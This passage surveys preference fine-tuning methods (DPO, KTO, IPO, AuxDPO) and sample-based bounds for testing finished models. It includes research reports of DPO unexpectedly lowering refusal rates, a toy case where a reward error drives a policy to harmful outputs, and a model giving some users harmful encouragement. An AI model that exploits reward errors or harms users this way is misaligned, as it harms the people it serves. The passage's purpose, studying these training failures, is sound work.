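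The geometry of the model explains how this can happen. A language model scores each possible next token by taking the inner product of a vector for the text so far and a vector for the token. DPO moves the text's vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected one's. Suppose that "No" is (−2, 1), "Never" is (−3, 0) and "Yes" is (2, 0), so that the first number measures how affirmative a token is. The direction from "Never" to "No" is (1, 1). A step in that direction changes the score of "No" by −1, of "Never" by −3 and of "Yes" by +2. "No" has gained 2 on "Never", as intended, but "Yes" has gained more, because "No" is a less emphatic refusal than "Never". (Real training also changes the token vectors.)

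For longer responses, Razin and colleagues compute a similarity score from the vectors the model produces while reading the two responses. They add up the vectors for each response, take the inner product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the chosen response's sum. When they trained on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, groups with higher scores always showed more displacement, and the chosen responses in the lowest-scoring group became more likely. The edit distance between the two responses did not predict displacement.

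In their most worrying experiment, they used DPO to try to make Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to every request, and a judge model ranked refusals above compliance. But both trained models already refused fairly often, so for more than 70 percent of the prompts both responses were refusals, and in those cases a separate reward model picked the better one. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5 to 54.8 percent for Gemma and from 74.4 to 33.4 percent for Llama, with similar drops on test prompts. The models had no other training goal that could have competed with refusing.

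Keeping only the 5 percent of pairs whose responses were least similar, after adjusting for length, prevented the drop, and keeping up to 15 percent worked about as well. Adding a supervised loss on the chosen responses also prevented it, but increased refusals less than filtering did. A developer who wants a model to refuse should therefore train on refusals paired with compliant answers rather than on pairs of refusals.

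Displacement isn't always bad, and Razin and colleagues think it may often be benign in general instruction-following. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) finds that one training step on a single pair also raises the probability of responses similar in meaning to the chosen one, with little effect on unrelated ones. Over many pairs, these side effects can interfere with each other and lower the probability of a chosen response. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) construct a case where such a drop is useful. Their dataset lacks the best response, but because the responses share features, DPO correctly makes the best response more likely and both labelled ones less likely. The same kind of extrapolation produced "Yes" in the example above, so whether it helps depends on which responses outside the data become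 more likely.

### How far KTO's reference point helps

KTO compares each response with the reference point z₀ instead of with another response, so the level of the implicit reward affects its loss. Suppose the log ratios are again −5 for the good response and −9 for the bad one, with β = 0.1 and z₀ = 0. Compared with before training, the loss on the good response has risen from 0.50 to 0.62, but the loss on the bad response has fallen from 0.50 to 0.29. The total has fallen from 1.00 to 0.91, so KTO penalises displacement but does not rule it out.

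Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that if the learning rate is too high, the implicit rewards of good and bad responses both decline. KTO's gradient for a good response raises that response's probability, but updates from bad examples change the same parameters and can lower it by more. The gradient also shrinks once a good response has become very unlikely. The classifier loss of Jung and colleagues handles this case better because it gives a good response more weight as the response becomes less likely. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) describes that loss as preserving informative gradients across samples. Neither loss contains a term for unlabelled responses, and Razin and colleagues leave testing KTO for displacement to future work.

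### Coverage

A guarantee about logged responses can extend to generated ones if the data covers everything the trained model might write. Song and colleagues measure coverage by a number C, the largest factor by which any policy the developer could end up with raises the probability of any response above its probability under the reference model, which they assume wrote the logged responses. They prove that DPO falls short of the best value of the KL-penalised objective by at most a constant times

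C · √ε

where ε is the average squared error of the implicit reward on the reference model's responses.

They prove that without such a C, DPO guarantees nothing about the objective. Suppose that the reference model gives only responses A and B, and that the optimal policy splits its probability between them. With β = 1, a policy whose implicit rewards are 0.01 too low on both has an average squared error of 0.0001. But its probabilities for A and B add up to 99 percent, so 1 percent goes to a third response that the reference model never gives. The policy's KL divergence from the reference model is then infinite, and the data contains no information about how good the third response is.

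A real language model gives every text some probability, so C is finite, but it can be so large that the bound is useless. In the record worked out at the beginning, the chosen response had a log-probability of −42. If the possible policies include one that always writes this response, C is at least e^42, or about 10¹⁸. The error ε would then have to be below roughly 10⁻³⁶ for the bound to be informative.

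Reinforcement learning with a separate reward model needs less coverage. If the reward model's scores are between −R and R, the KL divergence of the optimised policy is at most 2R / β, because training measures the penalty on the policy's own samples. The data then only has to cover policies within that distance. Song and colleagues acknowledge that even these policies can raise the probability of individual responses by an exponentially large factor, so the bound is better but may still be weak.

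Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO) is a compromise that adds to the DPO loss a KL penalty computed on fresh samples from the policy, which need no labels. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, HyPO ended at a KL divergence of 49 and won 50.5 percent of comparisons judged by GPT-4, while DPO ended at 69 and won 44.4 percent. The penalty limits how far the policy drifts, but the developer still doesn't know the quality of the unlabelled responses it drifts towards.

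### A small reward error can still be costly

Even with a KL penalty on the policy's own samples, a reward model that is accurate on average can lead to a bad policy. Suppose that one in a million of a reference model's responses is harmful, with a true reward of −1, and the rest have a true reward of 0. The reward model scores the ordinary responses correctly but gives the harmful ones a score of 2. Its average squared error on the reference model's responses is 0.000009, and a test on 10,000 of them would miss the problem 99 percent of the time.

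With β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the weight of the harmful response by e^20, or about 485 million, so it produces that response 99.8 percent of the time. The KL penalty is only about 1.4, less than the false reward of 2. The average true reward falls from almost 0 to almost −1. One moderate error on a response that the test data almost never contains is enough to cause this, whereas catastrophic Goodhart requires heavy-tailed errors.

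Low error on a reward model's test set therefore doesn't ensure low regret (the loss compared with the best policy). The bound by Song and colleagues is consistent with this, because C is about a million here. A developer can reduce the risk by raising β, or by labelling new samples from the policy as training moves it away from the reference model.

### When the model cannot represent the reward

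DPO's derivation assumes that the policy can take any set of probabilities, so some policy's implicit reward equals the true reward. A language model has far fewer parameters than there are combinations of prompt and response, so it may be unable to represent that policy. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO then finds the closest reward function that the model can represent, and that which function is closest depends on how often each pair appears in the data.

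In their example, responses A, B and C have rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The reference model gives each a probability of one third, and the policy has a single parameter θ:

π(A) : π(B) : π(C) = e^θ : e^(−θ) : 1

This policy can raise A relative to C only by lowering B. If we set β to 1 and nearly all the comparisons are between A and C, DPO fits their true reward gap of 1 with θ = 1. If nearly all are between A and B, it fits their reward gap with θ = −0.5.

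| Most common comparison | π(A) | π(B) | π(C) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
| A and C | 67% | 9% | 24% | 1.85 |
| A and B | 19% | 51% | 31% | 2.20 |

In the second row, training on unlimited data from raters who follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly made the policy worse than it was before training. The best response lost most of its probability because the policy had no other way to fit the comparisons between A and C. Reinforcement learning with the correct rewards could not lower the average reward, because it maximises reward minus a penalty and can always keep θ at 0.

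Coverage is excellent in this example, since no policy can raise a response's probability by more than a factor of 3. Gopalan and colleagues conclude that coverage alone is not enough. Their conclusion is consistent with the theorem of Song and colleagues, which also assumes that the implicit reward is accurate on the reference model's responses. No value of θ satisfies that assumption here.

The proposed remedy, AuxDPO, gives each training response an extra adjustable number to help fit the comparisons. A penalty keeps these numbers to reward changes that, at least for small updates, would not alter the policy reinforcement learning would find. After training on UltraFeedback, Llama 3.1 8B answered 39.3 percent of MMLU-Pro benchmark questions correctly with AuxDPO and 27.1 percent with DPO, up from 25.4 percent before training. This suggests that the problem matters outside toy examples,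 although the scores don't show how much of the gain comes from fixing it.

### Which comparisons the developer collects

The choice of pairs also affects the policy when preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry model. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) studies this effect, mainly for the pairwise method IPO. With unlimited data, IPO's best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by exp(w / β), where w is the response's Borda count, its average win rate against the responses the developer samples.

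They prove that no fixed way of sampling always gives the highest probability to the response that beats every other, when one exists. In the earlier example with two types of user, for instance, B beat both other responses but lost first place to A once C made up 4 percent of the data. For any set of preferences with an overall winner, some sampling distribution ranks the winner first, but the developer would have to know something about the preferences to find that distribution.

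Fine-tuning preserves the ranking of responses under every sampling distribution if preferences don't weaken as responses get further apart in the ranking. For responses ranked A, B, C, A must beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. Chen and colleagues prove that even then, sampling more of the better responses can widen the gaps between the responses' probabilities and make the model's output less varied.

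Repeated training can compound this. Suppose A beats B 60 percent of the time, β is 1, and each round's policy becomes the reference model for the next. Each round of IPO then multiplies the odds of A by e^0.1, whatever the mix of samples. A policy that starts at 50 percent gives A 52.5 percent of the time after one round and 99.3 percent after fifty. The KL penalty in each round only limits how far the policy moves from the previous round's policy. Chen and colleagues show that when preferences are cyclic, large updates on the model's own samples can instead make the policy oscillate without settling. DPO behaves similarly in their analysis.

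### Testing the finished model

A developer who samples from the finished model and scores the results needs none of these assumptions about training. The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality describes how precisely n independent samples locate the whole distribution of scores. If F is the true cumulative distribution and Fₙ is the one in the sample, then

P(the largest gap between Fₙ and F exceeds ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

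With 1,000 samples and 95 percent confidence, the true share of responses below any score is within 4.3 percentage points (ε ≈ 0.043) of the share in the sample, for all scores at once. The true median therefore lies between roughly the 46th and 54th percentiles of the sample. These bounds hold for any distribution of scores.

The same margin is far too wide for rare failures. If 1 percent of the sample falls below some score, the true share could be from 0 to 5.3 percent. Reducing the margin to 1 point would take about 18,400 samples.

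A developer who cares about one kind of failure, defined in advance, can get a much tighter limit. If the failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in 10,000 samples is (1 − p)^10,000, which drops below 5 percent once p exceeds about 0.0003. If the test finds no failures, the developer can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 3 in 10,000. The general inequality would give a limit of only 1.4 percent, because it covers every possible threshold. But at a rate of 3 in 10,000, a system that answers 10 million prompts a day could fail 3,000 times a day. Lowering the limit to one in a million would require about 3 million samples without a failure.

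### Prompt Risk Control

Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt Risk Control*, use bounds of this kind to choose among system prompts (instructions that a developer adds to every user's query), leaving the model unchanged. The developer picks a loss for single responses (such as a toxicity score), a risk measure for the whole distribution (such as CVaR), and the highest acceptable risk. For each candidate prompt, the program generates responses to a set of validation queries and computes an upper bound on the risk. It keeps the prompt if the bound is within the developer's limit.

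In one example, an organisation combines five instructions with five sample conversations to make 25 candidate prompts, and wants 95 percent confidence that at least 92.5 percent of responses have a toxicity below 0.05. The guarantee covers all the candidates that pass, so the organisation can choose the most helpful of them. Testing each candidate separately at 95 percent confidence would not be enough, because the chance that at least one bound is wrong could be much higher than 5 percent. The method needs only the model's outputs, so a developer could also use it to choose between fine-tuned versions of a model.

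The bound on CVaR comes from a bound on every quantile. Suppose that losses lie between 0 and 1, and that the worst tenth of a sample of 1,000 all have a loss of 0.2, so the sample's CVaR is 0.2. With a margin of 0.043, up to 4.3 percent of all responses might have the maximum loss of 1, so the upper bound on CVaR is (0.057 × 0.2 + 0.043 × 1) / 0.1, or 0.54. If losses had no maximum, there would be no upper bound, because a response too rare to appear in the sample could have an arbitrarily large loss. Zollo and colleagues also use Berk-Jones bounds, which are tighter near the ends of the distribution.

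### Testing whether one model dominates another

Samples can also show whether one model's scores have first-order stochastic dominance over another's. Suppose a developer draws 1,000 scores from each of models A and B. For both margins to hold together with 95 percent confidence, each must be about 0.047. If the share of A's responses at or below some score exceeds B's share by more than 0.094, then A does not dominate B.

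The developer cannot prove exact dominance from the samples without further assumptions. Either model might produce a few responses that score below everything in both samples, and if A produces more of them, it does not dominate B. If A's sample dominates B's, the developer can conclude only that every quantile of A is at least as high as the quantile of B 9.4 percentage points lower. As with ranking accuracy, this does not limit how bad A's worst responses can be.

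A bound on the size of the violation is more useful. For scores between 0 and 1, B's quantiles exceed A's on average by at most 0.094 more than they do in the samples. Melnyk and colleagues base AOT's penalties on similar notions of "almost" dominance, but a test like this one applies those notions to scores of the model's own responses.

### What the tests depend on

These results hold only for the scoring function used in the test. If a judge model misses half of all failures at random, a test of 10,000 responses that finds no failures limits the failure rate to 6 in 10,000 instead of 3. If the judge always misses one kind of harmful response, the test puts no limit on how often that kind occurs. The cost model and GPT-4 gave conflicting results for Safe RLHF, which suggests that the choice of judge can matter more than sampling error.

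The test prompts must also be independent draws from the same distribution as the prompts the model will receive. Zollo and colleagues extend some of their bounds to cases where the two distributions differ, but a user who searches for a jailbreak isn't drawing prompts at random. Small groups are hard to protect because a random sample includes few of their members. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, 2 percent of users received harmful encouragement. A random sample of 1,000 conversations would include about 20 with such users, enough to estimate their distribution of scores only to within about 0.30. A developer who can identify the group in advance can sample more from it, but might not have thought to check for the traits that set those users apart.

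Finally, the model must stay the same after the test. A developer who retrains on the failures needs new prompts for the next test, because the old ones no longer provide independent samples.

### Guarantees compared

The table uses "own outputs" for responses that the fine-tuned model generates.

| Method | What it guarantees | Over which distribution | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise training (DPO), low loss | Small average shortfall of chosen below rejected implicit rewards | Training pairs | None beyond the low loss |
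| Pairwise training (DPO), near-optimal policy | Nearly the best KL-penalised reward | Own outputs | Bradley-Terry preferences, coverage, accurate implicit rewards |
| Unpaired training (classifier loss) | An upper limit on the DPO loss | Labelled responses | Good and bad labels from the same prompts, or correct weights |
| Unpaired training (KTO) | No limit on displacement, though the loss penalises it | Labelled responses | – |
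| AOT | Dominance violation close to the lowest possible, with enough data | Implicit rewards of new responses from the same sources as the data | Bounded rewards, smooth policy class, exact minimisation |
| RAD | Lower risk than the reference model, by κ minus any reversals | Costs of own outputs | The policy meets the constraint, the cost model is accurate |
| 1,000 scored samples | Whole cumulative distribution within 0.043 | Scores of own outputs | Independent prompts from actual use, valid scores, unchanged model |
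| 10,000 samples without a failure | Failure rate below 3 in 10,000 | Own outputs | The same, with failure defined in advance |
| Dominance test, 1,000 samples per model | Dominance up to a shift of 9.4 percentage points, if one sample dominates the other | Scores of both models' outputs | The same for both models, with the same scoring function |
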